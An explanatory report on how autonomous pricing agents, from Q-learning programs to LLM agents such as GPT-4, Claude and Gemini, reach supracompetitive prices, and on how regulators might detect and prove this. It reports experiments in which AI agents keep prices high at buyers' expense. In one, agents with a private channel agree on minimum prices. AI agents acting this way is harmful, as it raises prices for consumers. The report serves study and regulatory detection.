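# Detecting and Proving Price Coordination Between Autonomous Pricing Agents Without Evidence of Intent

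## What a regulator would have to show

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set the prices of goods and services. Airlines and hotels have done this for decades, and online marketplaces have since brought the practice to small shops. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) cites a 2016 study of 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon, which identified some 500 sellers with automated pricing. It also cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry, which found that most online retailers tracked their competitors' prices and that two thirds of those used software to do it. These figures are old, and pricing software has become much more common and more sophisticated in recent years, according to *AI and collusion* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in the United Kingdom.

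Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one percent until the price reaches a floor. Other programs learn by trying out prices, recording the resulting profits, and moving towards the prices that earned the most.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) uses two online booksellers to illustrate a problem raised by learning programs. Each shop's pricing manager is unhappy with thin margins and installs a learning program. Neither manager knows that the other has done the same, and neither understands how the program works. Profits dip while the programs experiment, then prices and profits both rise and settle at a higher level. Nobody sent a message or planned the rise, but buyers now pay more than they would if the shops competed. A regulator that wanted to act would first have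 to show that the price is too high, which requires an estimate of what it would have been under competition.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Economists usually study this question in a small model market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used for their experiments with learning programs. Two sellers offer similar products, and each unit costs its seller 1. In every round both sellers post a price at the same moment, and each buyer picks seller 1, seller 2 or nothing. The share of buyers who pick seller 1 is

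q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing, which has quality 0 (and e⁰ is 1). The 0.25, usually written μ, measures how different the two products seem to buyers; the smaller it is, the more customers a small price cut attracts. Economists call this logit demand. Seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per round.

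The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a given round by changing its own price alone. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, puts it at 1.473 in this market. This is well above the cost of 1 because the products differ and each seller has some loyal customers, so a healthy margin is not a sign of wrongdoing. The monopoly price, 1.925, is what a single owner of both products would charge. A price is supracompetitive if it is above the competitive price and the two sellers would not have reached it by each pursuing its own short-term profit.

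| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of buyers | Own profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Both at a high price | 1.70 | 1.70 | 43% | 0.304 |
| Best price cut against 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 56% | 0.321 |
| Seller that a rival undercuts | 1.70 | 1.57 | 34% | 0.235 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 36% | 0.337 |

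To compare outcomes across markets, Calvano's team introduced a measure now widely known as the Collusion Index. It is actual profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit, so it equals 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. When both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. It is well above one half because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports the same pattern, with an index of 0.70 at the midpoint.

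Despite its name, the index measures only profit, whatever the cause. It also depends on benchmarks that shift with the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses the same demand with four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The index is negative when prices are below the competitive level, but also when they are so far above the monopoly price that buyers leave, so a low index does not guarantee low prices.

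### Why a high price can last

Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. Seller 1 could raise its profit from 0.304 to 0.321 by cutting its price to 1.57 and winning a larger share of buyers. It would make that cut if the market lasted only one round.

Repeated rounds can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70 until someone cuts the price, then charge 1.47 for good. A seller that cuts its price gains an extra 0.017 once but loses 0.081 in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. The later losses are therefore worth 0.081 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 0.017 when δ is above about 0.17. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95 in their main experiments, which makes the losses about ninety times as large as the gain.

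Shops must be more patient to sustain the monopoly price, because they gain more by undercutting it. The most profitable cut, to 1.66, raises profit from 0.337 to 0.412, and the threshold for the discount factor δ rises to about 0.39, close to the roughly 40% that Calvano and colleagues give. Harrington describes a milder rule that punishes for a single round and then returns to the high price, which can sustain a price of 1.70 if δ is above 0.21. Shops that reprice every day and discount the future at 5% a year have a δ above 0.999, so impatience will not stop them from keeping prices high.

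Sellers can coordinate prices without communicating if each expects that a cut today will bring low prices from its rival tomorrow. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026), a program that weighs future profits as well as immediate ones can come to behave as if it had this expectation, because it can learn from experience that a price cut leads to a run of low-profit rounds.

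The calculation shows that a price of 1.70 can last, but so can 1.47 and every price in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games identifies which outcomes are sustainable but does not predict which one a given learning process will reach. Determining that requires experiments and market data.

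### Coordination, interdependence and shared costs

Sellers' prices can be high together, or move together, for several reasons, and the law treats them very differently.

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate and agree. Software may then carry out the agreement. In a 2016 CMA case, for example, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and programmed their pricing tools accordingly. In tacit coordination, sellers keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions, without communicating. The rule in the calculation above is a collusive strategy, meaning a pricing rule that rewards a rival for high prices and punishes it for cutting them. Harrington defines collusion by the presence of such a strategy, and Calvano's team uses the same definition. High prices alone are not enough to show collusion, because a government price floor could also keep prices above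 the competitive level.

Mere interdependence is weaker than either. Even sellers competing as hard as they can will watch each other's prices, because the best price for one depends on the price of the other. In the model market, seller 1 earns the most by charging 1.57 when its rival charges 1.70, and by charging 1.47 when its rival charges 1.47. Its price rises and falls with its rival's, but it isn't rewarding or punishing anyone.

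Shared costs produce parallel prices even among sellers who ignore each other. In Harrington's example, all filling stations raise their petrol prices by about the same amount at about the same time when crude oil becomes more expensive. If the unit cost in the model market rises from 1 to 1.10, both sellers' competitive price rises from 1.47 to 1.56 at the same time. An observer who sees only these two price rises cannot tell them from one seller inviting the other to collude and the other accepting.

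### Five pairs of sellers

Five invented pairs of sellers make these differences concrete enough to try out any proposed test on them.

In the punishing pair, both sellers charge 1.70 because each seller's software has learned to punish a price cut. A seller that dropped to 1.57 would earn 0.321 for one round and much less in the rounds that followed.

The stuck pair also charges 1.70, but only because both programs stopped trying other prices too early. Neither would react if the other cut its price. Either seller could earn 0.321 every round by cutting to 1.57, but neither has discovered this. Calvano and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that in earlier simulations by other researchers, programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish a rival, still restricted output and raised prices. They also expect sellers to drop software that performs very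 badly. That is reasonable, but the stuck pair forgoes less than 6% of its profit, which a busy shop might not notice.

The high-cost pair competes fully. Its unit cost is 1.26, and at that cost the competitive price is 1.70. An outsider who believes the cost is 1 will calculate a Collusion Index of 0.71, when the true figure is 0.

The punishing, stuck and high-cost pairs post the same price in every round. Buyers respond to prices and don't know the sellers' costs or software, so the three pairs also sell the same quantities. A complete record of prices and sales would be identical for all three. A regulator relying on that record could mistake the high-cost pair's competitive price for coordination, and an order to return to 1.47 would halve that pair's margin.

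Prices can also be high without threats and without error on both sides. In the leader-and-learner pair, one seller posts 1.70 whatever happens, and its rival's learning program settles on the best reply, 1.57. The leader earns 0.235 and the learner 0.321, both more than the 0.223 each would earn under competition. Bichler and colleagues observed something similar between pricing agents built on large language models, where in some set-ups one agent held a high price as an anchor and the other learned to price profitably below it.

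In a shared-model pair, two sellers separately deploy the same AI model. If the model overestimates demand in a cold week, both prices rise that week. The prices move together because the model's errors affect both, even if neither seller's software reacts to the other's.

### Flagging, explaining and proving

An authority has three separate tasks. It has to find the suspicious markets among thousands, work out what causes the prices there, and, if it wants to impose a penalty, prove a violation to the standard a court demands.

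A screen is a statistical check on market data that flags a market for investigation. The CMA runs such screens with machine learning and other tools, but treats them as one part of its evidence and not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's more intrusive test examines the pricing software itself, but they write that a positive result is not a finding of collusion and cannot identify agreement or intent.

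A test for coordination can flag a competitive market, which is a false positive, or miss a coordinated one, which is a false negative. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a market reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Harrington suggests judging a ban on certain types of pricing algorithm by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that it prohibits an algorithm that colludes divided by the probability that it prohibits one that competes.

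A high likelihood ratio does not prove coordination. A screen that catches 90% of coordinated markets and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a likelihood ratio of 18. If 20 of 1,000 markets are coordinated, it will flag 18 of them and 49 competitive ones, so nearly three in four flags will be wrong. The screen is very useful for choosing where to investigate, because it narrows 1,000 markets to 67, but a flag alone cannot justify a fine, which in the UK can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover.

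An authority could prove that two pricing agents punish each other's price cuts and still lose in an American court, because the law requires an agreement and tacit coordination does not normally count as one. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can in some cases conduct a market investigation instead and remedy the effects of coordination without showing that the sellers had any understanding with each other.

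### The missing cartel evidence

Cartel cases do not usually depend on such fine economic distinctions, because investigators have emails, notes of meetings, or a participant who confesses. Harrington argues that judges look for evidence of communication because they cannot observe what managers are thinking. A court cannot tell from prices alone whether a manager matched a rival's increase out of fear of retaliation or because costs had gone up, but a message between the two removes the doubt.

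Authorities have built their detection methods around people who know about a cartel. Under a leniency policy, a cartel member who reports the others escapes some or all of the penalty. The CMA recently extended its policy to cover the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it also pays informants up to £250,000.

In Harrington's example of the booksellers, neither manager knows of any coordination, so neither can confess to it or trade information about it. A search of their offices would find an invoice for software and perhaps some favorable comments about the quarterly results. Evidence of the managers' intent would not help a regulator either, because they intended only to earn more, as every lawful business does.

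Harrington observes that when a program sets the price, the seller's strategy is in principle observable. An investigator can examine the pricing rule to check whether it contains a reward and a punishment, which isn't possible when a manager sets the price.

### What the authority can see

What an investigator can show with that idea depends on how much information they can access. Eschenbaum and Meylahn distinguish low, intermediate and high levels of information. Dividing these further, into five levels, helps to show which of the pairs an authority could tell apart.

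A regulator with only price data sees only the prices the agents actually charged. The punishing, stuck and high-cost pairs all show the same flat price of 1.70. Unless one agent happens to cut its price, the data don't show how the other would respond.

With demand and costs as well, the authority can calculate the competitive price and compare it with the actual price. If it correctly measures the unit cost at 1.26, it will clear the high-cost pair. But the case against that pair depends entirely on an error of 0.26 in the unit cost, and sellers know their costs much better than outsiders do.

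The algorithm's own logs partly close that gap. A log can contain the costs the seller entered, the sales that followed each price, and the results of any random price trials. An examiner can use these to estimate what the seller would have earned at a different price, given what its rival charged at the time. For the high-cost pair, no other price would have earned the seller more. For both the punishing pair and the stuck pair, another price would have earned it 0.017 more per round, and the examiner cannot tell from the log alone why the seller did not charge it.

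To separate those two pairs, the examiner needs a frozen policy, which is a copy of the pricing algorithm that has learning switched off and returns a price for any situation the examiner enters. If the examiner enters a rival's price cut to 1.57, the stuck seller stays at 1.70, while the punishing seller drops to 1.47 under the rule described earlier. But a high-cost seller whose software tracks its rival would also drop, to about 1.66, because that is its most profitable reply. The examiner therefore still needs some knowledge of costs and demand to judge whether a reaction goes beyond ordinary competition.

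Code and training data are the most that an authority could demand. They can show whether a person built in an instruction to follow rivals, or whether two sellers run the same model. But they are commercially sensitive and may reveal little. Harrington accepts that nobody can extract the pricing rule from the most relevant learning programs by reading their code, so examiners would have to run tests anyway. Many of these programs are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, and Nazzini and Henderson explain that the numbers in the middle layers may have no meaning a person could state. Bichler and colleagues found that whether their language-model agents kept prices high also depended on deployment choices, including how the model received the market history and whether it returned one price or a range of prices with probabilities, so an examiner with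 only the model and its written instructions could not have predicted the prices.

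## How pricing agents reach high prices without communicating

Pricing programs can reach the same high price in different ways, each of which leaves different evidence. Some programs learn to punish price cuts. Others stop experimenting before they find that a cut would be profitable, and others settle on a price just below that of a rival that never lowers its own. Researchers have produced all of these outcomes in simulations, first with simple learning programs and more recently with large language models (LLMs).

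### Learned reward and punishment

Most of the early experiments, including those of Calvano and colleagues, used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. In Calvano's experiments the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and there were 15 possible prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit, valued today, from charging that price in that situation. A round has four steps:

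1. The program finds the row that matches the last two prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It records its profit and finds the row that matches the new pair of prices.
4. It revises the one cell it has just used and leaves the others alone.

The revision follows the formula

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × highest estimate in the new row)

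where δ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, sets the weight of the latest result.

A program's table can come to reflect a rival's threat to punish price cuts even though nobody wrote that threat into it. In an example with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, both sellers charge 1.70 and earn 0.304 a round, which is worth 6.08 today if it continues forever. The program's estimate for a cut to 1.57 is also 6.08. The program tries 1.57 at random and earns 0.321. If its rival answers cuts with low prices, the highest estimate in the new row might be 5.80. The formula then lowers the estimate for 1.57 to 6.06, and the program goes back to 1.70. If the rival never reacts, the highest estimate in the new row would be 6.42 once the program had learned it. The formula then raises the estimate for 1.57 to 6.11, and the program starts to undercut.

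At first, each program picks nearly all its prices at random, and it does so less and less over time. After learning had finished, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, then let both follow their tables. The rival cut its price too, and over several rounds both returned to the high price. This response revealed that the programs had learned a strategy of punishing price cuts.

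Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, reproduced this pattern in the same market. They mapped where the programs' learned tables lead from every pair of prices. When both programs updated at the same time, there was only one pair of prices at which they stayed, and it had a high Collusion Index. After almost every price cut from that pair, the programs moved through a pair of very low prices and then back up.

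Later work has qualified the result. Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Epivent and Lambin in which the programs punished price rises as well as price cuts, even where they had learned prices below the competitive level. A sharp reaction to a forced cut therefore doesn't prove that the threat of that reaction keeps the price up. Training is also slow. Conjeaud's programs each made a million updates, which would take about 2,700 years at one update a day. A seller could train its program in a simulation first, but Conjeaud's team also cites a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which Q-learning programs did not price collusively outside the environment they had trained in.

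### High prices from too little exploration

Several economists dispute that the high prices in such simulations show a collusive strategy. A program that has hardly tried low prices has too little data to determine whether they would be profitable. This criticism appears in *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022; journal publication 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* by Abada and Lambin (2023). According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, both papers show that insufficient exploration can produce prices that look collusive.

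*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) points out that Abada and Lambin's programs remembered too little to make a threat. They still reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited, but not when it was unrestricted. These programs resemble the stuck pair.

A standard Q-learner revises only its estimate for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024) that prices depend on whether the program also works out what it would have earned at other prices. In the stuck pair, a program that did this would calculate that 1.57 earns 0.321 against a rival at 1.70, and would start to undercut that rival.

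When competing sellers use the same pricing software, their programs can fail to detect the gain from a price cut even if they experiment a lot. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two identical programs with no randomness run the same experiments at the same time, so neither gets data on what happens when it alone cuts its price. In the model market, if both programs cut their prices from 1.70 to 1.57, each one's profit would fall from 0.304 to 0.262. Each would register the cut as unprofitable, although cutting alone would have raised its profit to 0.321.

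Programs without memory can also drift towards high prices together. Conjeaud and colleagues explain this with two programs that each choose between a high and a low price. While both charge the low price, profits are poor and each program lowers its estimate of the profit from that price. If both update at the same moment, both estimates fall below the estimate for the high price at about the same time, and both programs switch to the high price. The better profits keep them there until one undercuts the other in a random trial and earns more, and the cycle starts again.

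Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same instant, although Western Australia has required petrol stations to do so once a day since 2001. When Conjeaud's team let the memoryless programs update independently, the Collusion Index fell to roughly the competitive level. When one program switched to the high price, its rival was still charging the low one, so the switch failed.

Programs with memory were more robust, but only if each could see its rival's current price. If a program saw only the average price its rival had charged since its own last update, the index was barely above that of programs pricing at random, and punishment was rare. The older simulations, in which all programs update at the same time, therefore probably overstate the risk where sellers reprice at their own times and cannot easily track each other's prices. The original finding still holds on websites that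 show every seller's current price.

### High prices without threats

Critics of Q-learning attribute high prices to poor learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices can also arise when one seller's program learns well and the other seller makes no threats. The learning program has a no-regret guarantee, meaning that over time its average profit is at least as high as the best fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The rival can choose its prices at random, with odds that stay the same whatever the learning program does.

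In the simplest version of the model, the cheaper seller makes the whole sale, cost is zero and the buyer will pay up to 1. Competition would push the price almost to zero. A seller that always charged 0.90 would sell nothing, because the learning algorithm it competes against would charge slightly less. The seller can instead draw its price at random, so that the chance of its exceeding any price p from 0.37 up to 1 is 0.37/p, and it charges a price of 1 in 37% of rounds. A learner that charges p then wins the sale with probability 0.37/p and earns 0.37 on average, whatever p is. If the seller adjusts these odds slightly, a price just below 1 becomes the learner's best choice, and the learner settles there. The random seller undercuts it in the other 63% of rounds and also earns 0.37 on average, so the buyer pays about 0.74 on average.

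Arunachaleswaran's team reports that figure from its numerical work as the least that such a pair of sellers can reach. The constants in its formal proofs are smaller. The proofs cover any no-regret learner and any rival strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing would. Both sellers gain, so neither has much reason to change its software.

Because the products in the model market differ, the leading seller does not need to randomise its price. It earns the most by posting about 1.63 in every round. A learner's best reply is 1.54, at which the leader earns 0.237 and the learner 0.291, compared with 0.223 each under competition. This is the same leader-and-learner pair, except that the leader posts 1.63 instead of 1.70 and earns slightly more.

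*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that an audit would catch the leader. The audit measures calibrated regret, the extra profit a seller would have made if, every time it charged a given price, it had charged the best alternative to that price instead. If prices stay above the competitive level, at least one of the two sellers must have such regret. The leader has regret because it would have earned 0.252 by charging 1.50 against a learner at 1.54. But that calculation holds the learner's price fixed. If the leader moved to 1.50, the learner would follow it down to about 1.48, and the leader would earn only 0.227. The leader fails the audit because it has found a price more profitable than the competitive one.

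### Language models as pricing agents

LLMs avoid the long training period because their developers have already trained them on vast amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the model market for 300 rounds. They chose GPT-4 because, of the five LLMs they tested, only it reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. In each round, an agent received its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula and could not send messages.

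Fish and colleagues instructed all agents to maximise long-run profit, but ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the first, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times. With the first ending, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the Collusion Index was about 0.55. Agents given either ending knew that a lower price sells more, and always said so when asked separately.

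A seller could easily write either instruction without thinking about its competitors, and common sense does not reliably predict the effect. The researchers also told the agents that earlier profit is better than later profit, which in theory weakens coordination. The average price did not change, and the agents wrote about price wars 1.7 times as often.

These runs date from late 2023 and early 2024, and results from newer models vary widely. In February 2026 Fish's team repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first ending, and found an average price of 1.79 and an index of about 0.43. Garra found the same difference between the two endings with DeepSeek-V3.1, but at lower prices. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price was 76% with the first ending and 29% with the second. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive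 level in more than 98% of rounds, while most open-source models clustered below that level.

Fish and colleagues also looked in the agents' written plans for a reason for the high prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's notes with a warning against price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the replacement was about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The written reasoning therefore influences prices, but the effect is small. Even with the sentences about undercutting, prices averaged 0.22 above the competitive level. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for part of the change.

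The evidence for punishment is weaker. With the first ending, agents cut their prices by an average of about 0.01 in the round after a rival cut its price by 0.10. Fish's team reads this as consistent with reward and punishment. But under ordinary competition, a seller choosing its most profitable reply would cut its price by about 0.04 in this market, so the agents' smaller reaction does not show that they punish price cuts as the punishing pair did.

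### More sellers, different models

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers are less alike. They ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, with agents using a freely available 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Two agents told to discount future profit at δ = 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, while two told to care only about the current round settled at 1.47, the competitive price. The model could evidently find the competitive price, so lack of exploration is a poor explanation for the first pair's higher price.

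A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one reached only 1.62. When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58. The second result fits the theory of punishment, since a seller cannot punish a cut that it does not notice. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, coordination holds only if

δ ≥ gain / (gain + ρ × loss)

where the gain is the extra profit in the round of the cut and the loss is what the seller forgoes in each later round. At a price of 1.70 these are 0.017 and 0.081. The threshold is 0.17 when the rival notices every cut and 0.68 when it notices one in ten.

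Keppo's team also reports that adding sellers breaks up coordination, but it overstates the effect by comparing every price with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the last column below uses the one for the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Increase reported by Keppo and colleagues | Increase over the correct competitive price |
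|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Four did about as well as two in percentage terms but stayed further below their monopoly price. The 15% for five sellers is probably too low, because those runs never settled and the researchers recorded the lowest of the five final prices. Adding sellers beyond three seems to weaken the effect, but it was still present with five.

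Pairing different programs had mixed effects on prices. An LLM agent and a Q-learning program never settled, and their prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. When a large and a small version of the same model competed, the large one set the price and the small one followed. They reached a price of 1.78, almost as high as two large models did.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* mixed models from four companies in a market of four sellers, with no communication. It used the cheapest version of each model, with little or no reasoning, and ran each mixture 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the Collusion Index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT, whose prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together reached 0.92, while a market with one agent of each kind averaged 0.02. Mixing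 models can raise or lower prices, depending on the combination, but with only 20 runs each, most of the individual comparisons are statistically uncertain.

Few of these markets behaved like the punishing pair. After round 30, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices in response to only about one new undercut in five. Many of the undercuts may have been too small to be worth answering, since a price one cent lower counted as an undercut. But in markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79, and the Gemini agents lost about a quarter of the gain from monopoly pricing as a result. The Gemini agents had stopped adjusting their prices and rarely retaliated, so the DeepSeek agents profited by staying just below them, much as in the leader-and-learner pair.

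In 4 of 20 Gemini runs, all four agents stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An investigator who relied on such notes would find an apparent admission of coordination from sellers that would have earned more by competing.

The experiment also shows how a shared model can align prices before agents interact. Before seeing a rival's price, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude agents opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model are more likely to converge on the same focal point, an option that stands out without any discussion. In the shared-model pair, a common starting point could matter as much as the common errors, especially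 if the agents soon stop adjusting.

### An experiment in which agents could talk

Some recent experiments let agents communicate, and those results are not evidence of coordination without communication. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a pricing game between three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost. In one version, the agents had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. This is explicit collusion, and the messages would be ordinary cartel evidence if an authority obtained them.

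In another version Anthropic removed all direct channels, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price if they competed fully, and the published description omits how high the prices were. This version therefore does not establish that agents reach high prices without direct channels, although the first shows that they readily agree when they have them.

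### Whether coordination requires punishment

Calvano and colleagues include reward and punishment in their definition of collusion partly because they regard a high price without punishment as a failure to maximise profit. This is true of the stuck pair, but not of the leader-and-learner pair in any way that would matter to the leader's owner, because the leader would earn less if it charged a competitive price and the learner followed.

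The stuck pair's mistake can also persist, because the loss is small and two copies of the same program may never generate the data that would reveal the mistake. A seller could discover it by trying a lower price on its own for a few weeks, but it would need a reason to suspect that profits could be higher.

Keppo and colleagues take the opposite view, that high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them. Fish and colleagues also define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Both are right about the harm, since a buyer who pays 1.70 is harmed just as much when the sellers' programs are merely stuck. But the outcome alone is too broad a test of coordination. Under that test, two independent mistakes count as joint conduct, and an authority that gets the costs wrong will include the high-cost pair too.

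A better test is whether a seller would still choose the same price if its rival's future prices did not depend on that choice. In the punishing pair, neither seller would. Each could earn more by cutting to 1.57 and refrains only because its rival would punish the cut, which makes this tacit coordination. In the leader-and-learner pair, only the leader would choose a different price. The learner takes the leader's prices as given and makes the most profitable reply, as any competitor would. The price is supracompetitive, but only the leader's choice depends on how its rival will respond, so calling the learner a participant would condemn ordinary competitive behaviour.

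The high-cost pair passes the test because 1.70 is already each seller's best price. Each seller in the stuck pair could earn more at a different price whether or not its rival would react, but it hasn't learned this. The fact that the shared-model pair's prices move together doesn't show whether the two copies of the model punish each other's price cuts or only make the same errors.

The distinction also affects which remedy would work. If the stuck pair's programs calculated what they would have earned at other prices, they would find the profitable cut and prices would fall. The same change might have little effect on the punishing pair, whose programs may already have learned that a cut raises profit for one round and lowers it afterwards.

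## Screens: warning signs in prices and bids

A screen uses data that an authority can collect without alerting the sellers, usually prices or, in public procurement, the bids firms submit for each contract. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, distinguish structural screens from behavioural ones. A structural screen flags markets where collusion would be easy, such as those with a few sellers who can all see each other's prices. A behavioural screen flags prices or bids that competing sellers would be unlikely to choose.

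Early behavioural screens had little success. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the US Department of Justice set up a unit in the 1970s to investigate public auctions with identical bids. The unit found no conspiracy in six years of work. The Federal Trade Commission looked for unusually high petrol prices, but the ones it found soon disappeared or had an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline.

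A cartel can easily avoid identical bids, and a high price is suspicious only if the authority knows what the price would have been under competition. Later screens instead measure how prices vary over time and how the sellers' prices relate to each other.

### Prices that barely move

Abrantes-Metz and her co-authors started from a proven conspiracy in which suppliers rigged bids for frozen fish sold to a US military purchasing centre. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price of frozen perch fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound. The standard deviation, which measures how much the weekly price varied around its average, rose from $0.08 to $0.28. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average price, rose from 0.022 to 0.095. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but far too little to explain the increased variability of frozen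 perch prices.

Such rigid prices have two theoretical explanations. Cartel members find it hard to agree on every price change, and a cartel that wants to avoid suspicion may pass on only part of any change in costs.

The team then looked for the same pattern in the daily prices of 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They found no suspicious clusters, meaning neighbouring stations with high prices and little variation. The highest coefficient of variation among the stations was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the coefficient had more than quadrupled when the perch conspiracy collapsed. The researchers accepted that the stations may have been competing, or that a screen modelled on one fish cartel may have been wrong for petrol. They doubted whether screening was a good use of an authority's resources.

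### Bids that costs do not explain

*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) compares bidders with each other. In a sealed-bid auction, a competing firm knows its own costs but not its rivals' bids, which has two testable consequences.

The first test is conditional independence. Once the analyst has accounted for every cost factor all bidders can observe, such as each firm's distance from the site, the unexplained part of one firm's bid should not help predict another's. Cartel members may fail this test because they set their losing bids around the chosen winner's.

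The second is exchangeability, which means that bids should depend on the firms' costs, not their identities. If two firms swapped costs, their bids should swap too. Cartel members may fail this test by competing less aggressively against each other than against outsiders.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to road-sealing contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They estimated how each bid depended on distance, spare capacity and local experience, and kept the unexplained remainders. For two firms whose remainders have correlation r across n shared auctions, the test statistic is

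z = √(n − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A z value beyond about ±1.96 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. For one pair of firms, the correlation r was −0.52 across 67 auctions, which gives a z of −4.7. When one of these firms bid unusually high, the other tended to bid unusually low, as they might if they were taking turns to win.

Of the 23 pairs of firms with enough shared auctions, four failed the independence test, compared with about one expected by chance. Three of those four pairs seldom bid in the same auctions. A fifth pair failed the exchangeability test, and the owners of both firms had been in trouble for bid rigging in the 1980s. But collusion would have implied profit margins much higher than two industry experts thought plausible, and Bajari and Ye concluded that competition was the better explanation.

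A failed test can also mean that the analyst doesn't understand the industry. A first attempt left out the firms' experience in each state, and many more results looked suspicious. Contractors recognised the pattern and explained that knowing the local regulations matters.

Passing both tests does not prove competition either. Bajari and Ye pointed out that a cartel of all the bidders could pass them by having each member calculate its competitive bid and multiply it by 1.1, because the bids would still follow costs. In 2003 they knew of no real cartel that had passed.

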